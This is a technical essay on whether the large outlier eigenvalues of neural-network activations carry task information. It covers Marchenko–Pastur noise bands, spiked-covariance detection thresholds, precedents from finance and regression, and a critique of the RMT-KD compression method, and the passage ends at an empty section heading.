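# Do the largest eigenvalues of a neural network's activations carry its task information?

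## What is an outlier eigenvalue, and why is it read as signal?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector called an activation. An image classifier has one activation per image at each layer. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has one per token (a word or a piece of one). In transformers, the activation researchers usually study is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. An activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. A single coordinate often has no clear meaning, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

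Researchers often record a network's activations over a dataset and work out along which directions they vary most. The amount of variation along each of these directions is called an eigenvalue. In trained networks, a few large eigenvalues tend to stand apart from a dense mass of small ones. Random matrix theory, the mathematics of large matrices with random entries, predicts what that mass would look like if the activations were pure noise. This prediction has led to a popular interpretation that the large eigenvalues hold what the network has learned about its task and the rest is noise. If that is right, engineers can shrink a network by removing the directions with small eigenvalues, and monitor it by tracking the directions with large ones. Otherwise, removing the small directions may discard some of what the network has learned.

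### Directions of variation

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers per input, so that each input is a point on graph paper and a dataset is a cloud of points. If both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the cloud is a long ellipse tilted at 45 degrees. The activation covariance, the matrix that records how the coordinates vary together, has 1 in its two diagonal cells and 0.8 in the other two.

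An eigenvector of a matrix C is a direction v that C stretches without turning, so Cv = λv, where the stretch factor λ is the eigenvalue. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors are the axes of the ellipse, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its axis. Here the long axis has eigenvalue 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the short axis has 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these axes and sorts them from largest eigenvalue to smallest. The first is PC1, and the first few together are the top directions. The share of variance an axis explains is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which for PC1 in this cloud is 1.8/2, or 90%. With p coordinates instead of two, there are p eigenvectors, all at right angles to one another.

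The covariance measures variation around the average activation, so the analyst subtracts that average first. This step, called centring, is easy to skip, but skipping it can change the answer. If the whole cloud is moved so that its average is (3, −3), the covariance stays the same. The uncentred matrix, which averages the products of the raw coordinates, equals the covariance plus a term for the average. That term adds 3² + 3² = 18 along the direction from the origin to the cloud's average. Its eigenvalues are therefore 18.2 and 1.8, and its top eigenvector lies along the short axis of the ellipse, the direction in which the points vary least.

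The literature uses both centred and uncentred matrices. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, subtract the sample mean. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, analyse an uncentred matrix of inner products between inputs, though they assume an activation function whose output averages to zero on Gaussian noise. When a real layer's activations have a large mean, the two choices can give different top directions.

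A large eigenvalue can also come from the scale of a single coordinate. If one coordinate has variance 100, all the others have variance 1, and no two are correlated, the covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 100. Language-model researchers call such a coordinate an outlier dimension. An eigenvector can mix all the coordinates, so it need not coincide with an outlier dimension. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, point out that analysts often rescale every variable to unit variance before running PCA. This rescaling removes outlier dimensions and turns the covariance matrix into a correlation matrix.

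### What pure noise looks like

Suppose a layer's activations had no structure, and every coordinate were independent noise of variance σ². All the eigenvalues of the true covariance would equal σ², and the cloud of activations would have the same spread in every direction. In a finite sample, however, some coordinates correlate by chance. PCA finds the directions in which these chance correlations have the largest effect on the variance, so the eigenvalues of the sample covariance spread out above and below σ².

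How far they spread depends on one ratio, γ, the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the result when both numbers are large. The eigenvalues fill the range between the edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

with density √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ) in between. If there are more dimensions than samples, so that γ exceeds 1, the matrix also has a block of eigenvalues at exactly zero. This mass of small eigenvalues is the bulk, and an outlier eigenvalue is one that lies clearly above its upper edge.

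How far above the edge an eigenvalue must be to count as an outlier depends on how much the largest noise eigenvalue varies, which in a finite sample is a little. *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis* (Johnstone, 2001) derives this variation for Gaussian noise. After suitable centring and scaling, the largest eigenvalue follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, and its variation around the edge shrinks in proportion to the number of samples to the power −2/3. With several thousand samples, the edge is therefore close to a sharp line.

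### A direction hidden in the noise

Real data often do not fit the pure-noise model. Baik and colleagues cite an example from Johnstone's paper, in which 162 recordings of men speaking one phoneme, each measured at 256 points, had several sample eigenvalues well separated from the rest. Johnstone introduced the spiked covariance model for such cases. It starts with noise that has variance σ² in every direction and adds variance θ_k along each of a few fixed directions u_k. The true covariance is therefore σ²I + Σ θ_k u_k u_kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Its eigenvalue along u_k is σ² + θ_k, and its other eigenvalues are all σ².

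Added variance produces an eigenvalue above the others only if it is large enough. Baik and colleagues proved that, with unit noise, a direction produces an outlier only if θ exceeds √γ, now often called the BBP threshold after their initials. Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue goes to the upper edge of the bulk, just as it would for pure noise. Their proof covered complex Gaussian data, and they only conjectured the same critical value for real data. They said they had no intuitive explanation for the value, which came out of the computation. Baik and Silverstein soon established the threshold more widely, and *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (Sakuma and Valeau, 2026) gives the general form. For noise of variance σ², the threshold is θ > σ²√γ, and a direction above it yields a sample eigenvalue near (σ² + θ)(1 + γσ²/θ).

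That value is always larger than the true σ² + θ, because PCA picks the direction in which the sample varies most and so includes some chance noise along with the real variance. The same noise tilts the estimated direction away from the true one. Johnstone and Yang, restating results that Debashis Paul published in 2007, give the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true eigenvectors. With unit noise, it is (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ) above the threshold and zero below it. Their version requires only finite fourth moments, not Gaussian data. The review *PCA in High Dimensions* counts inflated eigenvalues and misdirected eigenvectors among the most notable problems with PCA when dimensions and samples are comparable in number.

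For a layer with 768 coordinates, the width of the language model BERT-base, recorded on 7,680 inputs with unit noise, γ is 0.1 and √γ is about 0.316. The bulk runs from about 0.47 to 1.73, although every true noise eigenvalue equals 1. If one direction has θ = 1, the variance along it is double the variance elsewhere. Since θ exceeds √γ, an outlier appears at (1 + 1)(1 + 0.1/1) = 2.2. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.82, so the estimate is about 25 degrees off.

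Sampling noise cannot plausibly explain this outlier. Its position has a standard deviation of about 0.03, according to the fluctuation formulas that Sakuma and Valeau collect, and it lies 0.47 from the edge of the bulk. Although it stands out statistically, it explains only about 0.3% of the variance, because its value is 2.2 and the eigenvalues sum to about 769.

With the direction held fixed at θ = 1 and only the number of samples changing, the same formulas give the following.

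| Samples | γ | Bulk | Outlier | Squared cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 0 to 4 | none | 0 |
| 1,536 | 0.5 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 7,680 | 0.1 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.82 |
| 76,800 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 2.02 | 0.98 |

With 768 samples, the direction is not visible in the spectrum. The layer is the same in every row of the table. Sakuma and Valeau note that in the limit where samples vastly outnumber dimensions and γ goes to zero, the threshold also goes to zero, and every direction with added variance separates from the rest.

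Some applied work gets the threshold wrong by mixing two notations. Baik and colleagues, like Johnstone and Yang, describe a direction by its total eigenvalue ℓ, so their condition is ℓ > 1 + √γ. Since ℓ = 1 + θ, this is the same as θ > √γ. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026), a master's thesis that applies random matrix theory to network activations, defines θ as the added variance but gives the threshold as θ > σ²(1 + √γ), which is the formula for the total eigenvalue. In the example above, that would put the threshold at 1.32, and the direction with θ = 1 should have stayed hidden. The error doesn't affect a procedure that compares sample eigenvalues with the edge of the bulk, as Ettori's compression method does, but it makes the spectrum look much less sensitive to weak directions than it is.

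### From the stock market to neural networks

The practice of treating outliers as information and the bulk as noise became common in finance. Investors who use Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory estimate how stock prices move together from a correlation matrix of past price changes. With hundreds of stocks and a few years of daily prices, there are not many more samples than dimensions. In 1999 Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues asked in *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices* how much of such a matrix reflected real correlations rather than noise. This mattered to investors because the portfolios that the theory recommends as safest depend on the smallest eigenvalues, which sampling noise distorts most.

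Laloux and colleagues took 406 stocks from the S&P 500 index over 1,309 trading days between 1991 and 1996. They rescaled each stock to unit variance, so pure noise would have put the upper edge at about 2.4. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times that. Its eigenvector weighted all the stocks roughly equally, so it represented the market as a whole rising and falling together. Like every later user of the method, they didn't know the noise variance σ² in advance. Removing the market's share of the variance lowered σ² from 1 to 0.85. Several eigenvalues still exceeded the edge, so they let σ² vary freely and got the best fit at 0.74, which puts the edge near 1.8. With that value, 94% of the eigenvalues followed the noise curve. The remaining 6% accounted for 26% of the total variance and, in their judgement, appeared to carry some information.

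Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (2001), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data*, looked further into what the outliers meant. Their main dataset held 6,448 half-hourly price changes for 1,000 US stocks. The noise band ran from 0.36 to 1.94, and the largest eigenvalue was about 50. A control with 1,000 uncorrelated artificial series of the same length reproduced the theoretical band and had no outliers, so the finite size of the data could not explain those in the stock data. Price movement along the top eigenvector had a correlation of 0.85 with the S&P 500 index. After they removed that common movement, the next eigenvectors sorted stocks into recognisable groups, including electronics and computers, banking, oil and gas, car makers, drug makers and paper. One eigenvector combined telecommunications, metal mining and banking firms that did much of their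 business in Latin America.

This was persuasive because the outliers matched the stock index and the industry codes, which existed independently of the eigenvalues. The outliers also persisted over time. The top eigenvector for one period had an overlap of about 0.85 with the one computed a year later, and the overlap was lower for eigenvectors closer to the bulk.

In the same data, Plerou and colleagues found that the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues gave the most weight to the most strongly correlated pairs of stocks, such as the chip makers Texas Instruments and Micron, whose correlation of 0.64 was the highest in the sample. When two stocks move together, the difference between them hardly varies, so a strong correlation produces a short axis as well as a long one, as in the two-coordinate ellipse. These eigenvalues fell below the noise band, so they are consistent with the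 band itself being noise, but they show that low-variance directions can be informative.

In 2006 Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka challenged the noise band directly in *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise*. They used price changes every five minutes for 100 large American companies over about two years, some 40,000 time points. That gave about 406 samples per stock, compared with just over three for Laloux and colleagues. After removing the two strongest common movements, they found only 49% of the eigenvalues inside the noise band. When they cut the same data into short windows with three samples per stock, the figure rose to 89%, close to the 94% from 1999.

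The detection threshold accounts for much of this. At three samples per stock √γ is about 0.58, while at 406 it is about 0.05, so the long series can reveal correlations more than ten times weaker. Some of the excess may not be real correlation between stocks, however. Turbulent trading periods cluster in time, and Laloux and colleagues had already noted that this could lower the effective number of samples. A lower number would widen the true noise band, and some of the stray eigenvalues would then fall within it. Still, the comparison within one dataset makes it hard to argue that a good fit to the noise curve proves the bulk contains only noise. Guhr and Kälber, in *A New Method to Estimate the Noise in Financial Correlation Matrices*, reported a way to detect correlation structures hidden by noise. *Hidden Noise Structure and Random Matrix Models of Stock Correlations* (2009) described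 a noise band made of several sub-bands, with a structure tied to the top few market factors.

For a network, the coordinates of the activation take the place of stocks, and inputs take the place of trading days. There is good reason to expect outliers in a classifier to be meaningful. Suppose a layer separates two equally common classes, with one class averaging +μ, the other −μ, and unit noise around each. The covariance is then I + μμᵀ, which is a spiked model with one added direction, and θ is the squared length of μ. In the earlier example, θ = 1 means the class averages are two noise standard deviations apart, and the true eigenvector points from one class to the other. With several classes there are several such directions, but always fewer than the number of classes. Wang and colleagues mean this kind of structure when they call spikes the "primary spectral features (signal) of interest"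 and give class labels and the direction of the target function as examples. They add that some activation functions can create spikes even when the input has no such structure.

Applied papers often omit the qualification. Ettori (2026), in *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, writes that outliers "indicate structured, task-relevant directions" while the bulk is noise-like. The paper uses this distinction to detect false statements by language models and to compress networks.

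### Three claims in one

The popular reading combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*Outliers are not sampling noise.* This claim is about the data alone, and the Marchenko–Pastur law and the detection threshold address it. An analyst can support it without knowing the network's task, by comparing the spectrum with the noise curve or with an artificial control like the one Plerou and colleagues ran. The claim holds to the extent that the noise model fits, which requires that the samples are independent, the noise level is known and equal in all directions, and the analyst has subtracted the average.

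A spectrum alone cannot show that outliers carry task information, because the covariance contains neither labels nor outputs. If the two groups in the classifier example were bright and dark photographs instead of cats and dogs, the matrix I + μμᵀ and its eigenvalues would be the same. Carrying task information could also mean either that a direction predicts the correct output or that the network uses it to produce its output. An experimenter can test the first with labelled data, but testing the second requires changing the activation and observing the effect on the network's output.

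A good fit to the noise curve is weak evidence that the bulk carries no task information. A direction whose added variance is below √γ leaves the spectrum looking like noise even if the network uses that direction for the task, and √γ depends on how many samples the analyst collected.

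## Does standing outside the bulk make a direction relevant to the task?

Standing outside the bulk is neither necessary nor sufficient for task relevance. A direction unrelated to the task can produce a huge outlier, and a direction that predicts the correct output can produce no outlier at all. People who hold the popular view overlook this partly because they use the word "noise" in two senses.

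### Two meanings of noise

The spiked covariance model adds random noise to a few real directions. A trained network has no such noise when dropout is off. Dropout randomly silences parts of the network during training. Without it, the same input always gives the same activation, so all the variation in the activations comes from differences between inputs.

"Noise" can mean sampling error, which the Marchenko–Pastur law describes and which shrinks as the analyst collects more inputs. It can also mean variation that is irrelevant to the task, such as the effect of lighting on the activations of a network that only has to tell cats from dogs. More data won't remove that variation, because it is a real property of the activations. The Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't describe it, because the law depends only on σ² and γ.

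Sampling error is often tiny. In a layer with 768 coordinates recorded on 7.68 million tokens, any direction with just over 1% more variance than the rest produces an outlier eigenvalue. With that much data, an outlier is evidence of little more than unequal variance across directions, which practically any trained network has.

Statisticians who predict a response from principal components have run into the same ambiguity. *Targeted Principal Components Regression* (2020) separates two ways in which the usual method, which keeps only the components with large sample variances, can fail. In the first, low-variance directions of the true covariance affect the response, so discarding them loses useful information however much data there is. In the second, only high-variance directions matter, but their sample estimates point the wrong way, which more data can correct.

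### An outlier with no task information

The layer from the earlier example has 768 coordinates recorded on 7,680 inputs, so γ is 0.1. Suppose the network has to tell cats from dogs, and one direction tracks the brightness of the photograph, which is independent of the label. The variance is 100 along that direction and 1 along every other.

The sample covariance then has an outlier eigenvalue near 100.1, about 58 times the upper edge of the bulk. PC1 matches the brightness direction almost perfectly, with a squared cosine of 0.999, and explains 11.5% of the variance. Yet an input's position along PC1 does not change the odds that it shows a cat. The later layers can also give this direction zero weight, in which case brightness has no effect on the output and the training objective creates little pressure to remove it from the activations.

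### Task information with no outlier

Now suppose cats and dogs are equally common and their averages lie at +0.5 and −0.5 along some direction u. The activations have variance 1 in every direction around each average. The total variance along u is 1.25, so θ = 0.25, which is below the detection threshold of 0.316. The spectrum has no outlier, so PCA does not find u.

In this example u is the true PC1, so sampling error alone hides it. Green and Romanov's *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (2024) describes an extreme version, in which the top sample components explain none of a response that the top true components explain completely.

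An analyst with labels can estimate u from the same 7,680 inputs by flipping the sign of every dog activation and then averaging all the activations. This gives half the difference between the class averages. Each input contributes 0.5u plus its deviation from its class average. The deviations mostly cancel, leaving an error with variance 1/7,680 in each coordinate. Over 768 coordinates, the squared length of the error is about 768/7,680 = 0.1, while the squared length of 0.5u is 0.25. The error is nearly at right angles to u, as random vectors in high dimensions usually are, so the squared cosine between the estimate and u is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1), or about 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees.

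Labels help because they supply the sign of each input's class. When the signs are known, the class averages add up across inputs while the deviations cancel. PCA doesn't use labels, and the two classes would cancel each other in a plain average, so it uses squares and picks the direction with the largest variance in a 768-dimensional space. With so many possible directions, chance correlations can easily produce more variance than a weak class difference.

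With labels, the squared cosine is θ/(θ + γ), which is above zero for any positive θ. For PCA, which doesn't use labels, the squared cosine given in the previous section is this quantity multiplied by (1 − γ/θ²), which falls to zero at the detection threshold. In this example, PCA would need more than 12,288 inputs to begin to detect u.

One could object that such a direction isn't very useful. The best guess based on u alone is right only 69% of the time. With γ at 0.1, no direction hidden in this way could do better than about 71%, because a more useful direction would have produced an outlier.

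That objection assumes that each class has the same spread in every direction. Suppose instead that the class averages lie at ±0.9 along u, and that the variance within each class is 0.19 along u and 1 in every other direction. The total variance along u is then 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, so the true covariance is the identity matrix, which has no top directions. Even with infinitely many unlabelled inputs, their covariance would not reveal u. But if the classes are Gaussian, the sign of an input's position along u gives the right label 98% of the time. The labelled average still points close to u, with a squared cosine of about 0.89. Similarly, Cook (2007) notes in *Fisher Lecture* that when an experiment's design gives the predictors a covariance proportional to the identity, the eigenvectors have no useful relation to the regression.

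### How often does variance track relevance?

Constructed examples show what can happen, but not how often. Statisticians have argued about how often it happens since at least the 1950s because of principal components regression. In this method, the analyst replaces the predictors with their principal components, usually keeps the first few, and fits the response to those by least squares.

Choosing components by variance has some appeal, because a choice made without looking at the response can't overfit it. Cook connects this with R. A. Fisher's 1924 advice to choose weather variables for predicting wheat yields without looking at the yields. But in 1968 David Cox wrote that there was "no logical reason" why the response should not be closely tied to the least important component. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey conceded in 1977 that a malicious person could always invent such a response,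 though they believed nature was "tricky, but not downright mean".

Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, argued that it is easy to find regressions in which low-variance components matter, and gave four examples. In a chemical engineering dataset with nine predictors, one of the useful components explained 0.06% of the variance. In an economic example with six variables, the fourth and fifth components belonged in the regression although they explained only 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance. In a study that predicted the start of the monsoon from ten weather variables, the eighth component was the most important, followed by the second and the tenth.

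Jolliffe's fourth example, predicting the height of the cloud base above an airport, has a physical explanation. The height depends on humidity near the ground, which is measured by the gap between the air temperature and the dew point (the temperature at which the air would be saturated). The two temperatures rise and fall together, so their difference has a low variance compared with their sum. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, which included sea-surface temperature as a third variable, the last principal component was approximately this difference. It explained only 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

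These examples show that low-variance components can be useful. They don't show how common such cases are, because Jolliffe went looking for them. In physics, *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) describes a dataset with two very large eigenvalues and a long tail of small ones, and warns that choosing components by eigenvalue alone can make predictions less accurate.

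A mathematical argument also favours the top components. Li (2007), in *Comment*, asked whether the first component would tend to correlate best with the response even if nature were "neutral" about their relationship. Artemiou and Li (2009), in *On Principal Components and Regression*, proved a weaker version of Li's conjecture. For a linear response with random coefficients, a higher-ranked component is more likely than not to correlate more strongly with the response than a lower-ranked one.

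A short calculation gives the size of the advantage. Suppose the response is a weighted sum of the components plus independent noise, with weight β_i on the component whose eigenvalue is λ_i. The squared correlation between that component and the response is proportional to λ_iβ_i². If the vector of weights is equally likely to point in any direction, the probability that component i has a higher squared correlation with the response than component j is (2/π) arctan √(λ_i/λ_j). *On principal components regression with Hilbertian predictors* (Jones and Artemiou, 2018) credits this result to Ni (2011). The probability is 61% when λ_i is twice λ_j, and 94% when it is 100 times λ_j, as with the brightness direction.

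Jones and Artemiou also cite a result by Hall and Yang for linear models. When nothing else is known about the response, keeping the top components minimises the worst-case error in the fitted values.

These results compare one component with another, but the same calculation counts against the stronger, popular claim that the outliers together hold the task information and the bulk holds none. Since the weights favour no direction, the expected value of λ_iβ_i² is proportional to λ_i, so on average a direction's share of the predictable variation in the response equals its share of the total variance. In the brightness example, PC1 would account for 11.5% of the predictable variation, and the 767 directions in the bulk for the other 88.5%.

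The neutrality assumption is also hard to defend for a network. Training adjusts a layer's activations together with the weights that later layers apply to them, so those weights are not independent of the covariance. That dependence could favour the top directions if training increases the variance of directions that matter for the task, but later weights can also compensate for low variance. For example, a direction with variance 1 and weight 10 moves the output as much as one with variance 100 and weight 1.

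### Outliers before training

A network that has learned nothing can still have outlier eigenvalues, so an outlier alone is not evidence of learning. Benigni and Péché (2022) proved this in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks* for a single layer with random weights and random data. The layer multiplies each input by the weights and then applies an activation function, a fixed nonlinear function, to every coordinate. There are no labels and the data have no structure, so there is no task information for the outliers to carry.

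The average curvature of the activation function partly determines whether an outlier appears. If this average is zero, as it is for odd functions such as tanh, the largest eigenvalue goes to the edge of the bulk. Otherwise one or two eigenvalues can separate from the bulk, depending on the dimensions of the layer and on the kurtosis of the weights and data. Kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, is 1 for entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability and 3 for Gaussian entries.

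In one of their examples, the activation function is (x² − 1)/√2, the data entries are ±1, γ is 0.1, and the layer has as many neurons as input coordinates. There is no outlier with ±1 weights, but with Gaussian weights their formula gives one at 2.2, above the bulk's upper edge of 1.73. As the previous section showed, a class direction with θ = 1 also produces an outlier at 2.2, so an outlier's position doesn't show whether it comes from Gaussian weights or a class direction.

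This outlier arises because, with this activation function, a neuron's average output depends on the length of its weight vector. Gaussian weight vectors differ slightly in length, so the neurons have different averages. Benigni and Péché analyse an uncentred matrix, in which these averages add an extra direction that centring would remove.

Centring doesn't always remove the outlier, however. If the weights are ±1 and the data are Gaussian, the formula again gives 2.2, but now the inputs differ in length, and a longer input tends to raise the outputs of all the neurons together. The outlier reflects this variation between inputs, so it remains after centring.

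Benigni and Péché's proof requires a smooth activation function whose output averages zero on Gaussian inputs, so it excludes ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. They remark that without a zero average, there may be very large eigenvalues that are "typically non-informative". On standard Gaussian inputs, ReLU's output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. With 768 neurons, the mean adds about 122 to the uncentred matrix along a single direction, or 32% of the sum of all its eigenvalues. Without centring, PC1 would therefore be mostly the average activation, which is the same for every input.

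Structure in the data can also give an untrained layer informative outliers. Louart, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks*, gave a random layer two classes of Gaussian data with the same average but different covariances. They also used an uncentred matrix. Its first eigenvalues grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and their eigenvectors were "provably noninformative". With Gaussian weights, a smaller isolated eigenvalue had an eigenvector that reflected the classes, and a linear readout trained on the layer could partly tell them apart. With ±1 weights, that eigenvalue disappeared, and the readout's test error was always higher than the error from always answering zero.

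The shape of the bulk is no better evidence of learning. In *Mechanisms of dimensionality reduction and decorrelation in deep neural networks*, Huang (2018) studied deep tanh networks with random weights and weakly correlated inputs. The effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², fell from layer to layer. In the deep layers, more eigenvalues lay close to zero than the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts.

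### When the noise band is in the wrong place

Real activations also violate the assumptions of the noise model, which this section has so far treated as correct. These violations can create outliers that don't reflect any real structure in the data, let alone information about the task.

The Marchenko–Pastur law assumes independent samples, but the tokens in a document share a topic, an author and often the same phrases. As an extreme case, if an analyst records 768 independent activations ten times each and treats them as 7,680 samples, the formula puts the upper edge of the bulk at 1.73. But repeating the samples doesn't change the covariance, so pure noise still produces eigenvalues up to 4, and many of them would be mistaken for outliers. Real tokens are less repetitive than this, but the formula still puts the edge too low. Laloux and colleagues worried about the same error with turbulent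 trading periods.

The basic form of the law also assumes that the background has equal variance in every direction. Suppose half of the 768 directions have variance 1 and the other half variance 3, with 76,800 independent samples. An analyst who assumes a single noise level would set σ² to the average, 2, and get a noise band from 1.62 to 2.42. All 384 high-variance directions would then lie above the band, although none stands out from the other 383. More data makes the error worse, because the band narrows while the true variances stay the same.

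Finally, a spectrum may have no gap between the outliers and the bulk, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff on some other basis. For example, if the eigenvalues of a 768-coordinate layer fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first 10 directions would hold 41% of the variance and the first 100 would hold 72%, with no gap after either.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that the best networks have no clear cutoff between signal and noise in their eigenvalues. They studied weight matrices rather than activations, computing the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. In older or smaller networks, such as the 1998 digit classifier LeNet5, a few eigenvalues stood apart from a bulk that the Marchenko–Pastur law fitted well. They say these networks have a "size scale" that separates signal from noise. In larger networks, which they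 call modern, the spectrum was heavy-tailed, meaning that it fell off gradually over a wide range of sizes, and Martin and Mahoney found no such scale. Their examples include the image classifiers AlexNet and Inception, which are now more than a decade old.

They also produced this change themselves by training a miniature AlexNet with smaller and smaller batches, from 500 images down to 2. As the batches shrank, the spectra of its fully connected layers went from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy on new images rose. They attribute the heavy tails to correlations that training builds into the weights at every scale. If so, dividing the spectrum into signal and noise works worst in the networks that have learned the most.

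How far this applies to activations depends on the layer's inputs. If the inputs to a weight matrix W were uncorrelated and had unit variance, the covariance of its outputs, before any activation function, would be WWᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as WᵀW. These outputs would then have the same heavy tail. Real inputs have some other covariance C, which makes the output covariance WCWᵀ, so a layer can have a gap in its activation spectrum without one in its weight spectrum, or the reverse.

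## What have methods built on this reading shown?

An outlier eigenvalue need not carry task information, but a method that keeps only the outliers could still work well on real networks. The clearest attempts to build on this reading come from Amit Trivedi's group at the University of Illinois Chicago. *RMT-KD* (Ettori, Darabi et al., 2025) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law to choose which directions to remove from a trained network. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi et al., 2025) uses the same law to detect when a language model is making things up. Davide Ettori expanded both papers into a master's thesis, which has one version for Chicago and one for the Politecnico di Milano.

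Trained networks are often much wider than their tasks need. Engineers who want to narrow a layer usually decide how many directions to keep by a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of the variance. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives a theoretical cutoff. If the eigenvalues above it mark what the network has learned, then keeping only the corresponding directions should make the network much smaller and leave it about as accurate. Accuracy might even improve, because the cut would remove noise. The group's reported results agree with that prediction.

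### How RMT-KD shrinks a network

The "KD" in RMT-KD stands for knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Here, the larger network is the same network before its latest cut. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Train the network until its accuracy on held-out data levels off or passes a threshold, typically 90% of the score expected of the full model.
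2. Run 10% of the training data through it and record one layer's activations.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of their covariance. Take the median eigenvalue as a first estimate of the noise variance σ², then adjust σ² to fit the Marchenko–Pastur curve to the histogram of eigenvalues.
4. Calculate the upper edge of the bulk from σ² and γ, and keep only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed it.
5. Insert a fixed linear layer that projects the activations onto those eigenvectors, and narrow the layers that follow to match.
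6. Retrain the network on a weighted sum of two losses. One penalises wrong answers, and the other penalises output probabilities that differ from those of the network before the cut.
7. Repeat with the next layer, until the network is small enough, its accuracy has fallen too far or too few directions survive.

Ettori and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, a six-layer version they call BERT-tiny, and the image classifier ResNet-50, training all three from scratch. They trained the language models on three classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark: judging the sentiment of a sentence, spotting duplicate questions, and deciding whether a sentence answers a question. They trained ResNet-50 to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. For each network, the table compares RMT-KD with the rival distillation method that removed the most parameters.

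| Network | Method | Parameters removed | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | RMT-KD | 80.9% | +1.8% |
| BERT-base | BERT-of-Theseus | 48.3% | +0.6% |
| BERT-tiny | RMT-KD | 58.8% | +1.4% |
| BERT-tiny | DistilBERT | 54.8% | +0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | RMT-KD | 47.7% | +0.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive Representation Distillation | 45.4% | +0.6% |

Compression reduced BERT-base from 532 MB to just over 100 MB and made it nearly three times as fast on two of the tasks.

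The accuracy figures are less clear. The abstract of the RMT-KD paper reports "only 2% accuracy loss", but its results table shows a gain for every network. Elsewhere, the paper puts accuracy within two or three percentage points of the original. Ettori's Chicago thesis reports a slight drop in BERT-tiny's accuracy, but its table lists a gain of 1.4%. The loss may be for the worst task and the gain an average over tasks, but neither document explains the difference. Neither reports the spread over repeated training runs, so the safest reading is that accuracy hardly changed.

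A network that loses 80.9% of its parameters can keep more than 19.1% of its directions, because the number of parameters in a square weight matrix grows with the square of the layer's width. If the method had narrowed every layer equally, about 44% of the directions would remain, since 0.44² is about 0.19. The actual cuts differed from layer to layer, but a reduction of this size is compatible with keeping hundreds of BERT-base's 768 directions, far more than the handful of outliers in the popular picture.

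### Accuracy after retraining

Since retraining follows every cut, the final accuracy doesn't show that the discarded directions carried no task information. In the cats and dogs example, suppose a cut keeps the high-variance brightness direction and discards u, the direction that separates the two classes. Accuracy would collapse, but during retraining the layers before the cut could learn to encode the difference between cats and dogs along the brightness direction. The network would end up accurate even though the cut had removed the direction it was using to tell them apart.

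Accuracy measured immediately after each cut would distinguish this case from one in which the discarded directions held nothing useful. Ettori and colleagues report accuracy only after retraining. (Some work on pruning language models does without this retraining, and a later section takes it up.)

Retraining could also explain the small gains in accuracy. Ettori attributes them to the removal of "noisy and redundant directions". But step 1 allows the first round of training to stop at 90% of the expected score, and the compressed network then gets further rounds. Ettori says that all models had identical optimisation and data conditions, but not whether the uncompressed baseline received the same additional training. Distillation can also help by itself, since it improves how well the smaller network generalises, according to Ettori's survey of the field. A fair test would give the original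 network the same extra rounds of distillation without removing any directions.

### The missing equal-size control

RMT-KD uses random matrix theory only to choose how many directions to keep. The eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a cutoff are the top principal components, so ordinary PCA on the same matrix would keep the same subspace for the same number of directions.

This leaves two claims to test. An experimenter could test whether the top directions are special by replacing them with the same number of random directions, or of directions from the bottom of the spectrum, and retraining in the same way. Testing whether the Marchenko–Pastur cutoff is special would mean keeping the top directions but choosing their number by a simpler rule, such as the same fraction of every layer, while holding the total size equal.

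The RMT-KD paper, Ettori's Chicago thesis and the Milan version include neither test. They compare RMT-KD only with other distillation methods, which differ from it in architecture, training loss and final size. If RMT-KD beats DistilBERT, any of those differences could be the reason.

Random directions might do better than expected, because a random subspace with 44% of a layer's dimensions keeps, on average, 44% of the squared distance between any two class averages. Retraining could then restore much of what the cut weakened. If a random cut of the same size ended with the same accuracy, the experiment would have shown that the network was too wide for its task, but nothing about outliers. A clearly lower accuracy would be evidence that the top directions are a better starting point for retraining.

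### How the method sets its cutoff

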